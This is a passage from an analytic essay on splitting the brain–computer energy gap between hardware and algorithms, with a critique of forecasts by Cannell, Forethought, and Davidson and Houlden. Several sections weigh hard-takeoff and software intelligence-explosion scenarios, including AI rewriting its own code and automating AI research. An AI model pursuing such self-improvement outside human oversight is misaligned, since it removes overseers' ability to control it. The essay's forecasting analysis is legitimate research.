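The substrate must get all of the 6 and the algorithm all of the 7, because in each case the other factor makes no difference to that amount. The two factors are interchangeable in producing the −10, so each must get −5. The totals are 6 − 5 = 1 for the substrate and 7 − 5 = 2 for the algorithm.

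The average also gives consistent answers in both directions. *Decomposition analysis* (de Boer and Rodrigues, 2019) describes a similar problem with price indices. An index based on what people bought in the earlier year usually differs from one based on what they bought in the later year. In 1922 the economist Irving Fisher recommended the geometric mean of the two, partly because swapping the years then inverts the index. Likewise, moving from the brain to silicon multiplies energy use by 1,000,000 with the brain's algorithm and by 1/10,000 with the AI's, and the geometric mean is 10. Moving from silicon to the brain gives 1/10.

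The shares are still not predictions. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes the value as what a player can expect to add to a group that forms at random. The substrate's credit of 1 is therefore the contribution we would expect if a coin toss decided whether to swap the substrate or the algorithm first, but engineers don't choose the order at random. Anyone who used the 1 to predict that moving today's AI to neurons would cut its energy use tenfold would be wrong by a factor of 100,000, because its energy use would rise 10,000-fold.

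The four conditions also don't determine whether to divide the gap in joules or in orders of magnitude. In joules, the four invented energies are 100, 100,000, 100 million and a billion, and the gap is 99,900 joules. The Shapley value then gives the algorithm about +450 million joules and the substrate about −450 million. In orders of magnitude, the substrate's credit is positive, although both calculations satisfy all four conditions.

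The share credited to algorithms also depends on which quantity is divided. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the study by Ho and colleagues behind the estimate of 22,000, also estimates that the compute used for training grew about a millionfold between 2014 and 2023. If we multiply the two factors and compare their logarithms, algorithms account for about 42% of the combined growth. In the study's Shapley calculation, which divides the predicted improvement in guessing the next word, algorithms account for 19% of the improvement from a 2012 network to GPT-3. The periods differ slightly, but the shares differ mainly because the two calculations divide different quantities. Both Shapley studies also rely on fitted formulas for combinations that nobody built, so any error in how a formula treats an old algorithm with a modern amount of compute affects the shares.

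### Reporting the interaction

The economist Martin Biewen objects to splitting the interaction at all. Biewen (2012), in *Additive Decompositions with Interaction Effects*, proposes reporting what each change does alone, then adding whatever remains as a separate item:

gap = effect of substrate alone + effect of algorithm alone + interaction

For the invented case, the equation is 3 = 6 + 7 − 10. It includes the interaction term, −10, which can't be recovered from the Shapley values alone, since credits of 1 and 2 could also come from a gap with no interaction.

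In one example, Biewen examined why incomes in Germany became more unequal between 1999/2000 and 2005/2006. Changes in pay alone would have produced 35% of the increase, and tax reforms alone 25%. Together they produced 48% rather than 60%, an interaction of −12 percentage points. The changes in pay had moved more people into the lowest income group, where most paid no tax, so the tax cuts affected fewer people. Assigning the interaction to either pay or tax would hide this explanation.

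Biewen's method removes the dependence on order but still depends on the starting point. The 6 and 7 are the separate effects of changing a brain. Starting from the computer, moving to neurons has an effect of 4 and adopting the brain's algorithm has an effect of 3, so the equation becomes −3 = 4 + 3 − 10. The interaction is −10 either way. Someone trying to improve computers needs the version that starts from the computer, because nobody plans to make the changes to a brain that the other version describes.

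The method also needs all four energies, so it can't yet divide the real gap. When some of them are guesses, the error in each guess carries into the interaction term, so a large interaction may reflect a poor estimate of one port more than how well algorithms and substrates suit each other.

### When the ordinary product is good enough

When the interaction is zero, the fixed-algorithm comparison, the fixed-machine comparison, the Shapley value and Biewen's separate effects all give the same answer. A defender of the product formula only has to claim that the interaction is small compared with the effects that matter. Someone deciding whether to replace a data centre's chips can tolerate an error of 10% or 20%. Waiting for tests of every combination before multiplying the factors would waste good information.

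Interactions should generally be small between similar systems because, as Biewen points out, the interaction of two changes shrinks faster than their separate effects as the changes get smaller. If the effects vary smoothly, halving both changes roughly halves each effect but quarters the interaction. One generation of chips and one year of software are small changes compared with replacing silicon with neurons. Some algorithmic gains are also similar at different scales. Gundlach and colleagues found that switching from stochastic gradient descent to Adam, both common training methods, gave about the same gain at every size they tested.

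Measurements from successive GPUs support this defence for some programs. Chung and colleagues compared the H100 and B200 on models that generate video from text. Across 14 comparisons, the B200 used a median of 4% less energy, ranging from 6% more to 8% less. A single hardware factor would therefore predict all 14 results to within about 10%. For image generators, the B200 used a median of 15% less energy, ranging from 4% more to 23% less.

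Saad-Falcon and colleagues found even closer agreement when they ran four sizes of the language model Qwen3 on a B200 and an Apple M4 Max. For every size, the B200's accuracy per watt was 1.39 to 1.40 times the M4 Max's. This is probably partly luck, because the standard deviations of the Apple measurements were 12–27%. The B200's advantage in accuracy per joule varied more, from a factor of 1.6 for one model to 2.3 for another, because its speed advantage differed between models. Using one model's factor to predict another's energy could therefore give an error of about 40%, which is still small compared with most estimates of the gap between brains and computers.

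The approximation gets much worse for language models under different limits on delay. Across 72 comparisons, Chung and colleagues found that the B200 used a median of 35% less energy than the H100, but the results ranged from 53% more to 82% less. So the hardware factor varied more than eightfold across the comparisons, even though the two chips are successive products from the same company. One reason is that the B200 has more memory, so a large model fits on fewer GPUs, which saves the energy of passing data between them. But when users need very fast replies, spreading the work across more H100s can use less energy.

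With the next chip, even the ranking changed. Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026), in *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, compared the B200 with the B300, a newer member of the same generation. They measured how many images each chip classified per joule:

| Network | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.3 | 7.6 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 8.8 | 2.9 |
| ViT-Large | 5.11 | 5.68 |

The B300 uses about 10% less energy than the B200 on ViT-Large, which is a transformer. The other two networks are convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across an image, and on one of them, ResNet-50, the B300 uses 2.3 times as much energy as the B200. No single factor can therefore describe how replacing a B200 with a B300 changes energy use for both kinds of network.

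Zand and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the steps. ViT-Large runs a few large matrix multiplications, which keep the chip busy, and the B300 drew 95% of its rated power. ConvNeXt-Base runs many small tasks, and the B300 drew only 36%, which suggests that it was idle much of the time. The delay may come from starting each task, or from Nvidia's convolution software not yet being well suited to the new chip. The researchers couldn't tell which, but either way programmers might be able to remove some of the interaction without changing the chip.

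Other interactions are built into the hardware, so a software update can't remove them. The B300 processes 64-bit numbers at only about a thirtieth of the B200's speed because it has fewer circuits for them. Zand and colleagues found that the main part of a physics program ran 16 times slower on the B300.

In one comparison, two B300 machines with identical chips differed by a factor of 2.1 in how long a language model took to begin its reply, because they ran different builds of the same serving software. A buyer who tested only the slower machine would have blamed the chip. Measuring a hardware factor therefore requires keeping the model and all the software between it and the chip the same.

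Analysts can also mistake a factor from the product formula for the result of a swap. *The Price of Progress* (2025) divides the fall in the price of using open AI models by the fall in hardware prices and attributes the remaining factor, about 3 a year, to algorithms. It compares this with the factor of 3.1 that Saad-Falcon and colleagues credit to better models, which it describes as measured while "controlling hardware". But the 3.1 is only the gain in accuracy between two systems that differ in both model and chip. It also covers two years, which is about 1.8 a year, so the two estimates agree less well than they seem to.

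### Comparing only whole systems

Brains and GPUs differ far more than two Nvidia chips do, and a sceptic could reasonably conclude that we should compare only whole systems. The sceptic would argue that a brain's algorithm and its neurons developed together, and that any port to silicon is a new design whose energy use depends on its designer's skill. On this view, we can report how many joules a brain and a computer each use for a task, but we should not divide the difference between algorithm and hardware.

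Biewen's paper opens with a good argument for this view. If two people can achieve something only by working together, he writes, it makes no sense to ask what percentage each contributed. The Shapley value would give each person half, which may be a fair way to split a payment but doesn't describe what either could do alone. The huge range of estimates for ported brains and ported AI strengthens the sceptic's case, because the choice of port can even change the sign of the interaction.

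The argument is stronger against dividing the gap into percentages than against comparing parts at all, because some algorithms and substrates are still useful when paired differently. A person can carry out a computer's multiplication, and a GPU can simulate a patch of cortex, though both use far more energy than the original. Researchers can also compare chips by running the same simulation on each, or add one feature of the brain, such as sparse activity, to an ordinary AI model. These experiments answer definite questions without dividing the whole gap. Biewen still reports separate effects alongside the interaction.

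Comparing only whole systems is enough to choose between a person and a computer for a job, but it leaves out the information most useful to an engineer. The earlier invented cases showed that the gap can be 3 whether each change would save energy alone or only the two together would, so an engineer can't tell from the gap which is true.

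## How the division shapes forecasts of gains from chips and software

Forecasts of how far AI can improve usually treat chips and software separately, and their results vary widely. One puts the GPUs of 2021 within a factor of about 100 of their energy limits. In another, chips and software together gain 18 orders of magnitude. The forecasts differ partly because forecasters disagree about physics and learning, and partly because they divide chips from software differently.

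### Cannell's limits argument

Jacob Cannell wrote *Brain Efficiency* partly to predict how fast AI would improve after it matched people. If the brain uses a million times more energy than physics requires, chips could still become up to a million times more energy-efficient after they match the brain. This might take two decades at the usual pace, but AI that designs chips could do it much faster, a scenario called a hard takeoff. If the brain is already close to the physical limits, chips that match it will have little room left to improve, and takeoff will be slower.

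Cannell estimates the minimum energy for the brain's wiring and synapses. He treats a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long and assumes that each tile needs a minimum amount of energy to pass on one bit. For reliable signals at 1 volt, this comes to about 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, close to what real chips use. By the same rule, the brain's wiring needs between 0.1 and 1 watt. He then assumes that the more precise synapses are about as accurate as an 8-bit multiplication, which adds a minimum of 0.1 to 1 watt. Cannell puts the brain's power at 10 watts, so he concludes that the brain is within about an order of magnitude of the limit for an object of its size.

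He estimates that the GPUs of 2021 were one to two orders of magnitude from their own limits. He says the last generation of conventional chips could fit 100 times as many transistors into the same area but would be only about three times as energy-efficient.

These figures are all energies per operation or per bit moved. They suggest that the brain uses little energy per operation, but they don't show that a task needs as many operations as the brain performs. To predict a slow takeoff, Cannell also has to argue that the brain's algorithms are close to the best possible. He points out that people recognise an object in 0.1 to 1 second, which leaves time for only a dozen to a hundred steps between brain regions. Artificial networks trained on images also learn features like those in the visual cortex. He admits that it is hard to be definitive about this part of the argument.

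An algorithm with few sequential steps can still use many operations in total. One commenter on the essay imagined an image-processing algorithm that needed far fewer operations than the brain's but took a thousand sequential steps. Evolution would not have produced it, because neurons are too slow, but a chip could run it easily. The brain's algorithm could therefore be nearly the best for neurons and still be a poor choice for silicon.

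### The replies

In another reply, a commenter, apparently the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, questioned whether the limits matter for takeoff at all. Programmers might first match the brain with a very wasteful system, because companies are willing to run GPUs that draw hundreds of kilowatts. The system could then improve through better code, more training or more chips. Cannell's energy limits constrain only a fourth route, better chip designs, which the commenter expected to take too long to contribute to a takeoff lasting days or months.

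Other commenters argued that at Cannell's estimate of 1 kilowatt per artificial brain, power and cooling would cost about $2,000 a year, far less than a researcher's salary. Cannell agreed that energy would probably not be the main constraint on the first such systems. He thought it would still limit how many the world could run, and that the shortage of GPUs would push up their price.

Cannell later used his argument against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who thinks the brain is far from thermodynamic limits and that an AI could quickly become much more capable by rewriting its own code. Participants in the debate objected that thermodynamics doesn't limit gains from rewriting code, since better code can use fewer operations without changing the energy of each. Cannell answered that Yudkowsky's scenario also relied on large gains in hardware, and that the brain's software was reasonably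 efficient too. He acknowledged that his argument about software was softer and less quantitative.

*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* describes a 2023 prize contest about the physics. Byrnes, one of the four winners, rejected modelling a wire as a row of tiles that copy bits to each other. The Landauer limit applies to copying a bit because the copy overwrites whatever was there before. But on a wire a tenth of a millimetre long, the voltage rises everywhere at almost the same time, so no part of the wire has an old value for its neighbour to overwrite.

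Ege Erdil, another winner, suggested testing Cannell's lower limit of about 10 femtojoules per bit per millimetre on an ordinary cable. A third participant calculated this for 100 metres of coaxial cable. With a 1-watt signal, the cable loses 0.91 watts as heat and can carry at most about 160 billion bits a second. At that rate, it loses about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of the supposed minimum.

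The cable is good evidence against a universal limit, but it doesn't show that a nanometre-scale wire could do as well. The participant who did the calculation attributed chips' use of 10 to 100 femtojoules to engineering constraints. Those constraints could still slow progress for years, so Cannell may be roughly right about the next few generations of chips even if his theory of wires is wrong. The contest's organiser, initially sympathetic, came to think the tile model was probably invalid but still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible.

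### Twelve orders of magnitude plus six

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) is far more optimistic. This rough research note measures progress in effective compute, which is the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. It estimates that better software could add about 12 orders of magnitude and better chips about 6, and adds them to get 18. Building more chips could add another 5, but that would increase total energy use rather than efficiency.

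The software figure starts from a comparison with human learning. A person learns for about 30 years, or 10^9 seconds, which takes 10^24 FLOP at 10^15 FLOP/s. Forethought projected that training GPT-6, then a future OpenAI model, would take 10^29 FLOP. If each of the model's operations were as useful as one of a person's, the model's training would be 100,000 times less efficient than human learning, which gives the first 5 orders of magnitude.

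The rest comes from improvements on human learning. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, list seven, each with a range:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain |
|---|---|
| More training data for the size of the brain | 10 to 100,000 |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 |
| Better-quality data | 3 to 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
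| Combining the traits that make some people more able | 3 to 10 |
| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 |

Multiplying the low figures gives about 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ones gives 14. Davidson and Houlden reduce the 14 to 10, partly because some gains might be counted under more than one heading. They leave the 4 unchanged, although overlaps would lower it too. Adding the first 5 orders of magnitude gives a range of 9 to 15, and Forethought uses the midpoint, 12.

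Forethought's chip figure is based on the Landauer limit rather than the brain. At room temperature, this limit allows about 3 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule. Forethought assumes that an 8-bit FLOP erases about 10 bits, so the best ordinary chip could manage 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. Today's chips reach about 10^13, which leaves about 6.5 orders of magnitude of room for improvement. Only about 2 of those are available with current kinds of chip, similar to Cannell's estimate for 2021 GPUs. The two forecasts differ mainly on what could come after that.

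### Changing the brain's operation count

The first step depends on how many operations we assign to a brain. The table shows the results across Carlsmith's main range, from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, with the later improvements held fixed. The last two columns compare chips with the brain instead of the Landauer limit, using 10^13 FLOP per joule for chips and 20 watts for the brain. All figures except those in the first two columns are in orders of magnitude.

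| Brain's FLOP/s | FLOP in 30 years | Software step to the brain | Forethought's sum | Chip step to the brain | Software and chip steps to the brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 7 | 14 + 6 = 20 | −1.3 | 5.7 |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 5 | 12 + 6 = 18 | 0.7 | 5.7 |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 3 | 10 + 6 = 16 | 2.7 | 5.7 |

The last column never changes because it is the total energy gap. The projected training run would use 10^16 joules, about 500,000 times the 2 × 10^10 joules a brain uses in 30 years. As in the two-term formula, a higher count of the brain's operations means that chips account for more of the gap and software for less, but the total stays the same.

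In Forethought's sum, raising the brain's count a hundredfold removes 2 orders of magnitude from the software figure, but the chip figure stays at 6 because the Landauer limit doesn't depend on neurons. With nothing to offset the change, the total varies by a factor of 10,000 across the range.

The chip figure is also uncertain. Carlsmith's cap, which assumes today's designs for multiplier circuits, is about 10^19 FLOP/s at 20 watts, or 5 × 10^17 FLOP per joule. This reduces the headroom from 6.5 orders of magnitude to 4.7. Cannell puts the minimum for reliable signalling at about 1 electronvolt per bit, more than 50 times the Landauer limit, because switches working at that limit would make far too many errors. At 10 bits per FLOP, that leaves 4.8 orders of magnitude. Reversible computing might instead raise the limit on FLOP per joule.

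### What has happened to the projection

Forethought projected a training run of 10^29 FLOP by assuming that the jump in compute from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would match the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. That run would be about 5,000 times as large as GPT-4's, which took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

Known training runs are much smaller than the projected 10^29 FLOP. Grok 3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10^26 FLOP, in February 2025. The largest run in the data is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 1/200 of the projection. The training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). At that rate, starting from Grok 4 in July 2025, the largest runs would not reach 10^29 FLOP until late 2028.

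A new version number also doesn't guarantee a larger training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* argues that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5 because it could improve the model faster by working on the later stages of training. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, but Cunningham and colleagues describe data on training compute since 2024 as scarce.

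The size of data centres gives an independent check. Lee (2025) estimates in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest site could complete just over 20 such runs a month. At that rate, a run of 10^29 FLOP would take about two decades. Even the site that Lee expects to complete 225 a month by the end of 2027 would need 22 months. These figures assume 16-bit numbers, so using shorter numbers or several sites together would reduce the time. Even so, GPT-6 is very unlikely to have used anything close to 10^29 FLOP.

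A smaller training run changes the estimate only if the resulting model is as capable as the projection assumed. If a model whose operations were as useful as a person's took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, the first step would be 2.7 orders of magnitude instead of 5. Davidson and Houlden use 10^28 FLOP for an AI that can fully automate AI research, which gives a step of 4 orders of magnitude, with a range of 2 to 6.

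### Upward and downward gains

Davidson and Houlden also interpret their software gains as limits upwards, meaning how much more capable a model could become with the same training compute. The efficiency gap between brains and computers concerns the energy needed to do the same task to the same standard, so the relevant limits are downwards, meaning how far compute could be cut without losing capability. Davidson and Houlden think these limits could be much smaller.

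Cutting 10^29 FLOP by 12 orders of magnitude leaves 10^17 FLOP, about as much computing as a thousand chatbot queries use. Training a model as capable as the projected GPT-6 with that little computing seems wildly implausible. It is easier to imagine training a far more capable model with 10^29 FLOP, though nobody has shown that this is possible.

Training efficiency also doesn't translate directly into energy per answer. Davidson and Houlden reason that a fourfold gain in training efficiency makes a model two to four times as efficient to run. If that held over the whole range, a gain of 12 orders of magnitude in training efficiency would mean a gain of 6 to 12 in running efficiency. A forecaster therefore can't assume that the energy of a chatbot's reply would fall by the 18 orders of magnitude.

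### Adding two limits

Suppose that both figures were correct and used the same kind of operation. Let N be the number of operations in a task and e the energy of each. For every possible pairing of a program and a chip:

lowest N × e ≥ (lowest N) × (lowest e)

The real gain equals the sum of the two limits only if one pairing of algorithm and hardware has both the fewest operations and the lowest energy per operation. The sum is therefore an upper bound on the real gain.

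There is reason to expect the combined gain from chips and software to be smaller than the separate gains suggest. One of Davidson and Houlden's software gains comes from escaping the brain's physical constraints. Neurons can't share a weight between different parts of the brain, and synapses learn only from nearby activity. Computers don't have these limits, but sharing weights and sending corrections across a whole network require moving data, and chips save energy largely by keeping data in one place. A chip close to the energy limit might therefore have some of the same constraints as the brain.

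Here is an invented example of the problem:

| | Today's chip | Chip that saves energy only on local data |
|---|---|---|
| Today's program | 100 J | 1 J |
| Program with fewer operations that moves data widely | 1 J | 1 J |

Suppose a task uses 100 joules, and changing either the chip or the software alone cuts that by a factor of 100. Combining the two gains predicts a saving of 4 orders of magnitude, to 0.01 joules, but the best pairing of chip and software still uses 1 joule. Davidson and Houlden recognise part of this difficulty when they note that the brain's hardware and software evolved together. Software that improves on fixed chips can't evolve jointly with its hardware.

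Forecasters can also count one saving twice. Dally counts skipping zeros as a twofold gain in Nvidia's hardware, but a programmer who leaves the skipped multiplications out of the program's FLOP count would record the same factor of 2 as a software gain. Double-counting low precision causes a larger error. Davidson and Houlden include shorter numbers among the software changes that make models cheaper to run, but on Nvidia's Rubin chips the same change raises the rated FLOP per joule 12.5-fold. Counting it as both a software and a hardware gain would overstate the combined gain by more than an order of magnitude.

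A forecaster who measures software gains in joules can also count savings from locality twice, once under hardware and once under software, as in Dally's memory example. Forethought mostly avoids this mistake because it measures software gains in FLOP, and fetching data less often doesn't change the number of FLOP.

Measuring gains in FLOP can leave out some energy savings. A typical chatbot query uses about 1.1 × 10^-11 joules per FLOP in practice, roughly a hundred times the 10^-13 implied by Forethought's figure for chips. Batching requests and keeping chips busier could close some of that gap. These changes don't reduce the number of FLOP or improve the chip's rated efficiency, so a saving of up to 2 orders of magnitude would count as neither a chip gain nor a software gain.

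Forecasters who start from today's system and change only the chip or only the software at each step can miss gains that require changing both, such as those from running an irregular program on a chip built for it. Forethought's method has the advantage of basing its estimates on limits, so they can include these combined gains.

### Better software on fixed hardware

Some forecasts avoid adding gains from chips to gains from software by holding the hardware fixed. Davidson and Houlden imagine AI that can replace every researcher at an AI company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They assume that the company's computing power then stops growing, so only its software improves, and that the software starts 6 to 16 orders of magnitude below its limits.

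Whether progress speeds up depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort doubles. Better software provides more AI research labour. If r is above 1, each improvement produces enough extra research to make the next one arrive sooner. If r is below 1, the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the labour, and progress slows.

They reach their value of r through a series of adjustments:

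| Evidence or adjustment | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Efficiency gains in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
| No growth in compute for experiments | 3 |
| No new, larger scale of hardware to exploit | 1.7 |
| Improvements get harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

In the fifth row, Davidson and Houlden adjust for the interaction between hardware and algorithms. As chips became more plentiful, researchers could look for easy improvements that worked only at each new scale. With fixed hardware, no new improvements of this kind would become available. To estimate the effect, they compare two measurements of progress in image classification. Efficiency doubled every 9 months in a study that covered growing amounts of compute, but every 16 months in one that kept the level of performance fixed. They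 therefore multiply r by 9/16.

The forecast is very sensitive to the adjustment for fixed hardware. Without it, r would be about 2.1. If efficiency in the second study had doubled every 19 months instead of every 16, the same calculation would give a final r of about 1, the point where progress stops speeding up. The comparison is also indirect, because neither study held hardware fixed. Davidson and Houlden note that progress on fixed hardware might be slightly faster than the 16-month figure implies.

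To account for this uncertainty, they run the model many times with r between 0.4 and 3.6. In about 60% of the runs, AI makes more than three years of progress, at recent rates, in one year. In about 20%, it makes more than ten years' worth. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

Gundlach and colleagues are more pessimistic. Because the transformer's advantage grows with scale, they warn that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially. Recent estimates that algorithms become two to six times as efficient each year come from a period when compute was also growing quickly. At those rates, a gain of 12 orders of magnitude would take between 15 and 40 years. If some of the improvement came from using the same algorithms with more compute, that gain would take longer on fixed hardware unless automated research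 made up the difference.

Ho and colleagues explain that if progress depends on scale, better algorithms can raise capabilities much more on a large fixed compute budget than on a small one. A company that stopped adding computing power after building an enormous data centre could still have years of improvements to find, while a university laboratory with a few GPUs might gain little from the same discoveries.

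Scale dependence also affects a test that Cunningham and colleagues propose for whether AI progress can keep speeding up without more compute or people. By their calibration, progress can keep speeding up if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the gain since early 2025 has been about 9% per point, though it is probably rising. The 15% threshold assumes that a tenfold improvement in algorithms raises capabilities as much as ten times the compute. If the algorithmic improvement raised capabilities only half as much on fixed hardware, the threshold would be about 31%.

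Cunningham and colleagues also give the best reason for optimism, which is that researchers with fixed budgets would look for different algorithms. Davidson and Houlden's forecast depends on something like this, because it requires software to improve by several orders of magnitude without larger machines to run on. Their adjustment to r is a reasonable attempt to account for the problem, but it is based on a comparison of image classifiers and may not apply to language models.

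Separating algorithms from hardware doesn't always affect a forecast's conclusion. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer with a fixed budget to one whose budget grows exponentially. The paper multiplies yearly gains in algorithms by yearly gains in hardware and uses the same gains for both developers, which would be wrong if algorithms help large budgets more. But it proves that, on any test with a maximum score, the two developers' scores eventually converge even if their effective compute grows at different exponential rates. A smaller algorithmic gain for the fixed-budget developer would therefore delay the convergence but not prevent it.

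### Disagreements about facts and about the division

Two forecasters disagree about a fact if they expect a given machine to use different amounts of energy for the same task. If they expect the same amount but attribute different shares of it to chips and software, they disagree only about the division.

| Disagreement | Type | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The minimum energy to send a bit along a nanometre-scale wire | Fact | Measurements on very small wires |
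| How few FLOP it takes to train a model as able as a person | Fact | Training one, which would give an upper bound |
| How fast software improves when compute stops growing | Fact | Sustained research on a fixed budget |
| Whether one machine can approach both limits | Fact | Energy measurements for many pairs of programs and chips |
| How many operations to assign to a synaptic event | Division | Agreeing on a unit |
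| Whether low precision belongs to chips or software | Division | Agreeing on a rule and counting the saving once |

The estimate of 10^24 FLOP for a human lifetime can belong to either type. If it means the number of operations a brain performs in 30 years, it depends on the unit we choose. But it could also mean that some program could use 10^24 FLOP to learn as much as a person does, which is a claim about what programmers could achieve and may be false. Forethought's first step relies on this second meaning, because software can improve by 5 orders of magnitude only if such a program is possible.

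Cannell and his critics have a similar problem with the word "efficient". Someone could accept all his figures for the energy of synapses and wires and still expect a fast takeoff, because those figures don't show how many operations intelligence requires. That number is a matter of fact, but no one can derive it from the Landauer limit or a measurement of the brain's power.
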